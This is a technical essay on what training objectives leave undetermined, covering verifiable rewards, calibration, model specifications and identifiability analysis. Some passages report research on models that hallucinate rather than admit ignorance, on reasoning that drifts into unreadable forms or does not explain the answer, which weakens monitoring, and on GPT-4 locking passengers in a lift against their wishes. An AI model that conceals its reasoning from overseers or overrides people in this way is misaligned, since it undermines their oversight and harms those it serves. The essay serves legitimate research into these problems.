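The objective alone does not explain this success. When only one response in a training pair contains the phrase, raters prefer that response about 94% of the time. The second network should therefore remove information about the phrase from the other part, and nothing in the objective marks the phrase as irrelevant to the reward. The training data could have looked the same if raters had liked the phrase itself. Another method with a similar limit on information but no separate second part lost only 4.0 points, so the limit probably accounts for much of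 the improvement.

The limit breaks the tie, and it could just as easily discard a feature that people care about. Asking raters to compare responses that differ only in the phrase would break the symmetry itself.

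## Grading schemes and written rules

When a computer can check answers, developers can train a language model on a fixed grading scheme instead of people's comparisons of responses. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so one can see directly which responses get the same reward.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

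Under this scheme, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing scores p on average, so it is better than abstaining unless p is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why language models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date would score about 0.003 on average, which is more than the 0 for "I don't know".

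Although the scheme gives errors and admissions of ignorance the same score, it favours guessing over admitting ignorance, because a guess may be right. The two policies tie only on questions that the model never gets right. GRPO makes no update on those questions, but a habit of guessing learned on others would probably carry over to them.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. A developer who picks models by these scores will favour models that guess, whatever the training reward was. Hallucinations first arise in pretraining, however, so grading does not explain their origin. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

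Their remedy is a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering is worth

p − k·(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
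| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold, so that answering only when confidence exceeds that threshold is the best policy under every penalty. If the threshold were unstated, a cautious model would score higher under one penalty and a bold model under another.

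*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a similar change in training by giving some reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also state how confident it is. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, then "I am 50% sure" and "I am certain" score the same, so stated confidence is an undetermined distinction. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, break this symmetry with the reward

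c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model says 60%, and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

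Some penalties that favour honest confidence still score a deliberately wrong answer above an honest attempt. Under a logarithmic penalty, for example, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on maths problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

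| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths: with calibration term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Adding the calibration term reduced accuracy very little. Without it, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, as it would be for a model that always claimed certainty. The original model was already overconfident, and the correctness reward did not change that.

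The model did have some information about which of its answers were right. On HotpotQA, the probabilities it gave its answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, while its stated confidence did no better than chance (0.50). This is close to a dormant outcome, though on maths the token probabilities were nearly useless too (0.52). Prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

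The problem remains on unfamiliar tasks. Even the model with the calibration term was sometimes highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another.

### Different reasoning with the same answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to monitor them by reading it. If the reward depends only on the final answer, all reasoning that leads to that answer gets the same score. A model that reasons in English would therefore get the same reward as one that replaces every English word with a code word but otherwise works identically, because both give the same answers.

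Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove a general version of this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define language drift as the KL divergence of a model's output from human language. Rewarding only answers allows unlimited drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning keeps it bounded. They count any sequence of models in which the reward never falls as a training run, so the proof shows what the objective permits but doesn't predict what training will do.

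A well-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the reward depended only on the answer's correctness and the response's format. The model's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

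The reward would have been the same for reasoning in Finnish, so it did not determine which languages the model used. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixture of English and Chinese to the pretrained model, which had learned mainly from text in those languages. A KL penalty discouraged changes in the reasoning, but its weight was only 0.001. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty could slow a gradual drift but not reverse it.

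*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes a controlled test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language, language consistency gradually declined. With the reward, consistency stayed stable, maths performance was about the same and coding was slightly worse. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small-scale experiment in which an accuracy-only reward reduced consistency to zero and a similar extra term restored it without reducing accuracy. These declines don't prove that mixing languages helps a model reason, because almost any change to a model that starts out consistent would make it less so.

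Sullivan and Koller found that drift arises when a task is new to the model, so that training can't simply draw out a skill it already has. Runs that started from the same model and used the same data drifted in different ways, so the drift looks partly random. They also describe a 2025 study by Jose, in which leading reasoning models sometimes wrote passages that people could not understand. Removing those passages made the models considerably less accurate, so the passages were useful to them.

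Sullivan and Koller's most worrying claim is that limiting drift must also limit the reward, so making reasoning easier to monitor would harm performance on the hardest tasks. Their theorem doesn't support a claim this strong. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model that reasons in ordinary English is wrong once in a million attempts. The difference in answers alone gives a drift of about 1.1 nats, and the drift grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that answers alone can produce the divergence, but they still count it as language drift, and by their measure a clear English proof that few people would have found is also drift.

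### Reasoning that does not explain the answer

A model's readable reasoning may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with small transformers that learned to find paths through mazes. They trained the models from scratch so that no earlier training could influence the result. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the path. In a second version of the data, each record came from a maze other than the one in its example.

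They then trained the models further with GRPO. In the table, a record is valid if every step is legal and the steps lead to the path the model gave. The table gives validity only for solved mazes.

| Training | Loop-free mazes solved | Valid records | Cave-like mazes solved | Valid records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct records, then GRPO | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
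| Swapped records | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Swapped records, then GRPO | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of the loop-free mazes, so records helped a great deal even when they described the wrong maze. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy fell and then rose as the swapped share grew. They suggest that consistent records matter more than correct ones.

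The results after GRPO are consistent with an objective that does not determine the records. Validity stayed near 98% in one model, fell by almost half, to 43.4%, in another while accuracy rose, and never appeared in models that began without it. But a single illegal step makes a whole record invalid, so the fall may exaggerate how much meaning was lost.

Pretrained models can also benefit from training on incorrect reasoning. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a question-answering experiment in which Llama and Qwen models gave better final answers after fine-tuning on incorrect intermediate steps than on correct ones.

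Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined what happens when a pretrained model trains on a reward for answers alone. They used two measures:

- *Causal importance*: cut the reasoning short at each point, make the model answer, and measure how much the probability of its final answer changes.
- *Sufficiency*: check whether a second model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question.

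When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 40 tasks, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them and the sufficiency of that reasoning fell on 17. Tasks where the reasoning started important or sufficient tended to end that way. The rank correlation between initial and final values was 0.40 for importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. Pretraining and instruction tuning therefore had a lasting influence on these properties, which the reward did not measure directly.

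Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. This suggests that answer-only rewards can indirectly favour meaningful reasoning when the model needs it to answer correctly.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first was a small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning, which strengthens the helpful tie-breaker. The second was to reward causal importance and sufficiency directly, which breaks the symmetry. On these tasks, the second remedy improved reasoning while matching the accuracy of the answer-only reward.

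### What a set of rules can define

Developers also write rules in words, and logic offers an exact test of which distinctions a set of rules can make. The mathematician Alessandro Padoa devised a way to prove that one term in a theory can't be defined from the others. It involves finding two interpretations that make every statement in the theory true, contain the same objects and agree on all the other terms, but differ on the term in question. If the term could be defined from the others, the two interpretations would have to agree on it too.

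Suppose a shop's only rule is to serve people if and only if they are customers who have paid. Ann is 40 and Ben is 10, and both are customers who have paid.

| | Customers | Have paid | Served | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | Ann, Ben | Ann, Ben | Ann, Ben | Ann |
| Second interpretation | Ann, Ben | Ann, Ben | Ann, Ben | Ben |

The rule is true in both interpretations, and only the list of adults differs, so "adult" is not definable from the other terms. Swapping Ann and Ben also leaves the lists of customers and payers unchanged. Any condition built only from "customer" and "has paid" is therefore true of both people or of neither, so the rules alone give no basis for treating the adult and the child differently. This argument resembles the one for YY and YZ in the word puzzle. The shop could still turn away a child who had not paid, but it would do so because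 of the missing payment.

If we add the rule "only adults may buy wine", the rules use the word "adult" but don't define it, since both interpretations of the word still satisfy them if nobody buys wine. Adding "an adult is a person aged 18 or over" defines the word, as long as people's ages are already fixed.

The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse in 1953 for first-order theories, whose statements use "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", with the last two applying only to individual objects. If no pair of interpretations like Padoa's exists, the theory implies an explicit definition of the term. In a first-order theory, a term is therefore identifiable from the others exactly when the theory implies a definition of it in terms of them.

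### Rules for language models

A language model that runs the shop has already learned from ordinary text what children are and that shops should not sell them wine, so it may well refuse to sell Ben a bottle even if no rule mentions age. Padoa's method correctly shows that the rules alone do not settle the matter, but the meanings the model learned earlier can, often as the shop would want.

These meanings can also have unexpected results. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety.

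Interpretations of written rules can become part of a training objective. AI companies publish documents, called *model specifications* or *constitutions*, that describe how their models should behave. In a method called constitutional AI, a model judges which of two responses better follows a written principle, and developers train on these judgements. If two judges interpret the principle differently, they supply different rewards.

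In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that specifications fail to settle. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value on a scale from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

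Different companies want different behaviour, so disagreement among all twelve models doesn't necessarily mean that any one document is flawed. The five OpenAI models are a better test because they share a published specification. Three models from different companies judged whether the answers complied with it, and the table gives the majority verdicts on 1,000 requests of each kind. A failure is a response that the judges rated non-compliant or ambiguous.

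| Requests | All five comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

More varied answers would partly explain the increase in the middle column, since a wider range is more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative, because variety should make it less likely that all five answers fail. When all five did fail, Zhang and colleagues often found conflicting principles. For example, answering a request with both harmful and legitimate uses could violate safety rules, while refusing could violate the instruction to assume good intentions.

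Other cases were true ties. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to make a gun. Only some suggested safer forms of protection, but the judges passed every answer. The specification did not distinguish these more helpful refusals from the rest.

The judges often disagreed as well. Each judge flagged between 35.5% and 48.1% of 5,000 responses, and any two of them agreed on 67.5–76.8%. Judges who each flagged 40% at random would agree 52% of the time, so the wording constrained them only moderately. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

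He and colleagues found similar disagreement with more ordinary material. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and had five open models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, the verdicts were split on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one about acting solely for humanity's benefit, they were split on more than 85%. The second rule has little bearing on most conversations, so some of the disagreement may be about whether it applies.

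They then borrowed 12 principles of interpretation from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or according to its purpose, and told all the judges to follow the same one. On the five rules with the most disagreement, judges given no principle were the least consistent, or nearly so. Many principles improved consistency on a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did on the rule about humanity's benefit. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made verdicts more consistent.

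Both remedies make judges agree more with one another, but not necessarily with the people who wrote the rules. If those people meant "harm" to include damage to someone's reputation, but the judges all read it as physical injury only, the judges will agree and still train the model on the wrong rule.

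## Carrying out the analysis on a language-model training run

To forecast what a training run will fail to teach, a developer could work through five steps:

1. List every quantity through which the model can affect the objective, such as its next-token probabilities or its final answers.
2. Find the transformations of the model that leave those quantities fixed.
3. Where training uses several losses at once, keep only the transformations that leave all of them fixed.
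4. Check whether the data and the learner have the corresponding symmetries. If both do, the impossibility theorem for the word puzzle applies. If not, look for a tie-breaker and measure it.
5. Name the situations after training in which the remaining hypotheses give different outputs.

### A pipeline with four responses

Suppose a language model has only four possible responses to a maths question. Its developers pretrain it on text, tune it with DPO, and then use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the preference data, raters compared only the readable right response with the readable wrong one. The table shows two runs that start from the same pretrained model.

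| Stage | Right, readable | Right, unreadable | Wrong, readable | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Preference tuning, run 1 | 48% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Preference tuning, run 2 | 12% | 48% | 4% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, run 1 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, run 2 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Four probabilities that add up to 1 are determined by three numbers. Pretraining fixes all three if the question occurs often enough in the text. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses that raters compared, which is 3 in both runs. The final reward depends only on the total probability of the two right responses.

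If the developers trained on the DPO loss and the reward at the same time, a transformation would have to preserve both the ratio and the total. One number would still be undetermined. For example, probabilities of 36%, 36%, 12% and 16% have the same ratio and total as run 1 after preference tuning, but the right answers are unreadable half the time. Training on a comparison between the two right responses would determine the remaining number.

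Developers usually run the stages one after another, however, so a later stage need not preserve what an earlier one fixed. When the later stage rewards two responses equally, the earlier stages determine how often the model gives each. Suppose the reinforcement learning includes a weak KL penalty that keeps the model close to the preference-tuned one. The best policy multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so the two right responses keep their earlier ratio, 2 to 1 in run 1 and 1 to 4 in run 2. Both runs end with a perfect reward, but someone monitoring the model by reading its working would be unable to follow it 33% of the time in run 1 and 80% of the time in run 2.

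The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because pretraining has already given the model different associations with readable and unreadable text. The analysis finds the distinction that the objective leaves open. Predicting how training will settle it requires measuring a tie-breaker, as Razin and colleagues did with their similarity score for preference pairs.

### Automated searches in systems biology

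With four responses, one can find the transformations by hand. Systems biologists have software for harder cases. Their models are differential equations for quantities such as protein levels, only some of which can be measured. A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if perfect measurements would determine its value.

For example, the FitzHugh–Nagumo model describes a nerve cell with two changing quantities, x1 and x2, and four unknown parameters:

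x1′ = c·(x1 − x1³/3 − x2 + d)

x2′ = (x1 + a − b·x2)/c.

Only x1 is measurable. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, sorts the available algorithms into two families. Algorithms of one kind eliminate the unmeasured quantities. For the nerve cell, writing y for x1, this gives

y″ = (c − b/c)·y′ − c·y²·y′ + (b − 1)·y − (b/3)·y³ − (a − b·d).

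Perfect measurements of y would determine every coefficient, and so b, c and the combination a − b·d, but not a or d separately.

Algorithms of the other kind take y and its successive derivatives at one moment and calculate a matrix of how each depends on every unknown. If the rank of the matrix is lower than the number of unknowns, the measurements don't determine all of them. The nerve cell has six unknowns, counting the starting values of x1 and x2, and the rank is 5. To find which unknowns are undetermined, the software removes each unknown's column in turn. If the rank falls, the measurements determine that unknown. The rank test usually takes less computation than elimination, but it is only local, so it can miss discrete alternatives such as exchanging two compartments or flipping a sign.

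A search finds only the kinds of transformation it looks for. *Testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method* (2020) proposed a test that one can do by hand: multiply each unknown by a factor and see which factors leave the equations unchanged. Villaverde and Massonis (2021), in *On testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, applied it to the nerve cell. The only factor that worked was 1, so the test classified every parameter as identifiable. It missed a symmetry that adds instead of multiplying:

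x2 → x2 + ε, d → d + ε, a → a + b·ε.

Finding a scaling symmetry proves that a parameter is not identifiable, but a parameter can be unidentifiable even without one. Similarly, someone who checks a reward only for shifts and rescalings could miss other symmetries.

This software can handle only small models. Rey Barreiro and Villaverde (2023), in *Benchmarking tools for a priori identifiability analysis*, ran 13 tools on 25 problems with up to 29 unknown parameters. On one of the largest, a model of a signalling pathway, the fastest local tool took 8 seconds and another took more than nine hours. Only two of the seven global tools finished, and one probably gave a wrong answer. They usually counted an answer as wrong if most other tools disagreed with it. They reported that no existing tool could analyse models with hundreds of parameters.

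Later work ran into similar limits. *Increasing certainty in systems biology models using Bayesian multimodel inference* reports using only the local test because the global one was intractable for its larger models. *Practical indistinguishability in a gene regulatory network inference problem, a case study* (2025) describes screening a family of gene-network models. Thousands were identifiable, but the analysis of many highly nonlinear ones had not finished after 24 hours on a computing cluster. The paper also warns that the family might have a more complex symmetry that several algorithms had missed.

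These searches are infeasible for the billions of weights in a language model. *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability of biological models* describes one way to reduce the computation, which is to split a model into smaller submodels. A training pipeline is already divided into parts, and the formulas that turn outputs into a score are often very small. For instance, we can treat the four rewards in a GRPO group as unknowns and the four advantages as measurements. Unless all the rewards are equal, the rank is 2, so there are two independent ways to change the rewards without changing the advantages. One is to add the same constant to every reward, and the other is to rescale them all by the same positive factor.

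### Measuring flat directions

When algebra is impractical, one can measure how the loss curves around a trained model using the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. One can also use *Fisher information*, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the probabilities that the model assigns to the data. If either is zero in some direction in parameter space, that direction may correspond to a distinction that the objective leaves undetermined.

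In the thermometer model y = a·x1 + b·x2 with the three original examples, the curvature of the loss is 18.7 in the direction that raises a and b together, and zero in the direction that raises a and lowers b. Adding the example (1, 0) with target 3 changes the curvatures to about 14.25 and 0.25, in nearly the same directions, so the loss is no longer flat in any direction.

Ersoy and colleagues prove a general version of this for an exact fit. Let H be the Hessian before the task includes a new constraint, and let u be the gradient of the quantity that the constraint fixes. The new Hessian is

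H + u·uᵀ,

so a flat direction v of length 1 acquires a curvature of (u·v)². If u is independent of the gradients of the earlier constraints, the rank of the Hessian rises by exactly one, and so does the rank of the Fisher information. Ersoy and colleagues work this out for linear networks and for deep linear networks, whose layers multiply by matrices with no nonlinear step in between. Language models are nonlinear and never fit their data exactly, so the count may not carry over.

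Curvature can also appear without the model learning anything. An L2 penalty of (β/2)·(a² + b²) adds β to the curvature in every direction. The direction that raises a and lowers b then no longer looks flat, but its Fisher information stays at zero because the data contain no information about it. Ersoy and colleagues show the same for reparametrisations. In a network that multiplies its input by u·v, raising u and lowering v to keep the product fixed changes no output, but this direction can have a curvature of 2β under the penalty. A developer who wants to know what the data determine should therefore leave the penalty out of the calculation.

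The Fisher information can also be zero for a distinction that the model later learns. If u and v are both zero, a small change to either one leaves their product at zero, so the Fisher information is zero. Yet the data may fully determine what the product should be, and the model may learn it later in training.

The rank also misses near-symmetries, because it drops only when a symmetry is exact. For the slightly mismatched thermometers, the rank is 2, although training would almost certainly stop before the model learned the correct split. The ε-identifiability modulus handles such cases better.

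Harmless symmetries also make the ones that matter hard to find. In a linear network with 1,000 hidden units, one can insert any invertible 1,000 × 1,000 matrix after the first layer and undo it in the next without changing any output. These changes form a million-dimensional family, and a single distinction that the objective leaves open is easy to miss among them.

Redesigning the network to remove such symmetries is only a partial solution. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which fixed random weights or missing connections make the hidden units formally different. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, the units may still be able to compute the same functions on them, so an approximate symmetry remains on those inputs. For example, a unit with no connection to one pixel may recover that pixel's brightness from neighbouring pixels.

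A more direct filter is to move along each flat direction and keep it only if the output changes on a prompt from step 5. This keeps the thermometer model's flat direction, which changes the prediction at (1, 0), and drops every reparametrisation. But it also drops any direction that changes the output only on prompts nobody tried.

### Comparing finished models

Comparing the internal activations of copies of a model retrained with different random seeds might reveal a distinction that no test question covers. However, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to be cautious about this comparison.

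Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on XOR, a task with two binary inputs whose answer is "yes" exactly when the inputs differ. Gradient descent from random starting weights found six distinct networks, which solved the task with two different kinds of function. The researchers also constructed larger networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between activations. Conversely, networks with different functions could have highly correlated patterns.

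A network can contain duplicated or rescaled units, extra units that cancel out, and units that no later unit uses. All of these change the activations without changing the output, and the more spare units a network has, the more its activations can vary in this way. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer and under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest norm restores a unique pattern. For an audit, comparing outputs on the deployment questions is safer.

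### Testing whether a data set has a symmetry

Step 4 requires knowing whether the data have a symmetry, which a classifier can test. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (*To Augment or Not to Augment?*, 2025) apply random transformations to half of a data set and train a small network to tell the transformed examples from the rest. An accuracy of 50% on new examples suggests that the data have the symmetry, and a higher accuracy shows that they do not.

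For handwritten digits and quarter turns, the classifier's accuracy was 87.5%, the best possible because a quarter of the random turns leave a digit upright. Lawrence and colleagues also tested a data set for language models in which each text lists the atoms of a crystal. The classifier recognised shuffled lists with 95% accuracy, even though the order of the atoms has no physical meaning. A forecaster who relied on the physics would therefore have assumed a symmetry that the text lacked. Earlier work had found that shuffling the atoms during training made a language model worse at generating crystals.

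The test could show whether two drug names are interchangeable in a training corpus. The developer would swap the names in half of the documents and check whether a classifier can tell those documents from the rest. However, the developer has to specify the transformation in advance, accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier is too weak, and the basic test ignores labels. Lawrence and colleagues tried a version that checks whether an example's orientation helps predict its label. It worked on artificial data but was inconclusive on real data sets.

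The result also does not reliably predict what a model will learn. A data set of three-dimensional shapes and one of small molecules both had strongly preferred orientations. Training on rotated copies lowered accuracy on the original shape test set from 78.7% to 62.8%, but it improved predictions of most of the molecules' properties.

### From components to whole runs

The method already works on components that can be written down exactly, such as the division in GRPO, a mask schedule or a grading rule. Each of these is short enough to analyse completely, and researchers have confirmed several predictions about them by changing the component and retraining.

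Nobody appears to have shown that this analysis works on a full language-model training run. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) consider pretraining, preference tuning, deployment and evaluation, and ask what the available data could determine at each stage. In one of their examples, the only evidence about a design change comes from an automated judge that favours long responses. Its scores are not enough to determine the change's true effect on users, and collecting more of them only makes the biased estimate more precise. They call for such analyses but do not carry one out on a full run.

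The four-response pipeline suggests why this is hard. Its final outcome depended on a ratio left over from preference tuning, and that ratio depended on details that the preference loss ignored. In a real run, a developer would have to track such leftover quantities for every kind of prompt through every stage. Ideally, the developer would also check the forecast by repeating the whole run several times, but few can afford to do that for a large model.

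### Recovering the reward from a tuned model

An auditor can also start from the finished model and ask which reward its behaviour fits. If training with a KL penalty has reached its optimum, the formula behind DPO gives the reward as β·ln(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. This requires probabilities from both the tuned and reference models, and training may stop well short of the optimum.

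In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) infer a model's reward from its responses alone. They trained four small language models (135 to 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic text, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward, so the true reward was known. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before this training and one from after, and fitted a reward to rank the later response higher. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", which are pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

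They then retrained an original model with the recovered reward. About 6% of its responses were toxic, compared with 9% for a reward from standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% for the true reward. The recovered reward is useful for this task, but the evidence that it is closer to the true reward is mixed. The table gives results for the largest model with one of the two loss functions they tried.

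| Method | AUROC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures identified without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

An auditor who doesn't know the true objective would need the version without labels. That version was the best classifier but the furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text describes its distance as the lowest.

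Patel and colleagues also prove that their method shrinks the set of rewards that fit the data, and conclude that it reduces the ambiguity. The proof supports this conclusion only weakly. For one of the two loss functions, the method requires a larger gap between the scores in a difficult pair. Any linear reward that already ranks every pair correctly can meet this requirement if we multiply it by a large enough number, which changes no ranking. The stricter condition therefore removes small versions of a reward and keeps larger versions that rank everything the same way. These versions are related by the scale symmetry, and removing it does not help us choose between rewards that would lead to different behaviour.

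### Bounding behaviour in new situations

A model's observed behaviour may rule out some actions elsewhere, even when it does not determine what the model will do there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove what an observer can conclude if the agent chooses whatever it expects to have the best result, and if its expectations about its actions are correct in the environment where people observed it.

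One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. Among those patients, treatment B always works and treatment A works half the time. The AI will now treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

The data determine B's advantage for the 40% who would have been at level 1 anyway, and this contributes 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the average. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what happens when a drug changes their blood pressure, so their contribution could be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The AI may therefore believe that B's average advantage is anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

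If 90% of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates, the known part would be 0.45 and the unknown part would be between -0.1 and 0.1. B would then be better by at least 0.35 under every set of beliefs that fits the data, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. This is a limited safety guarantee that does not depend on knowing the tie-breaker.

Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds still hold under weaker assumptions but are looser. If the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the observed frequencies, the lower end of the range falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI pursues a proxy that usually agrees with the intended measure of health, the lower end falls to −0.64. Observing the AI in several environments tightens the bounds, much as it helps to identify a reward.

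The observer also has to know what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some part of its environment will be different, not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision from the agent's past behaviour. A developer who releases a general-purpose language model may be close to that position, since nobody can list in advance how users' requests will differ from the training prompts.
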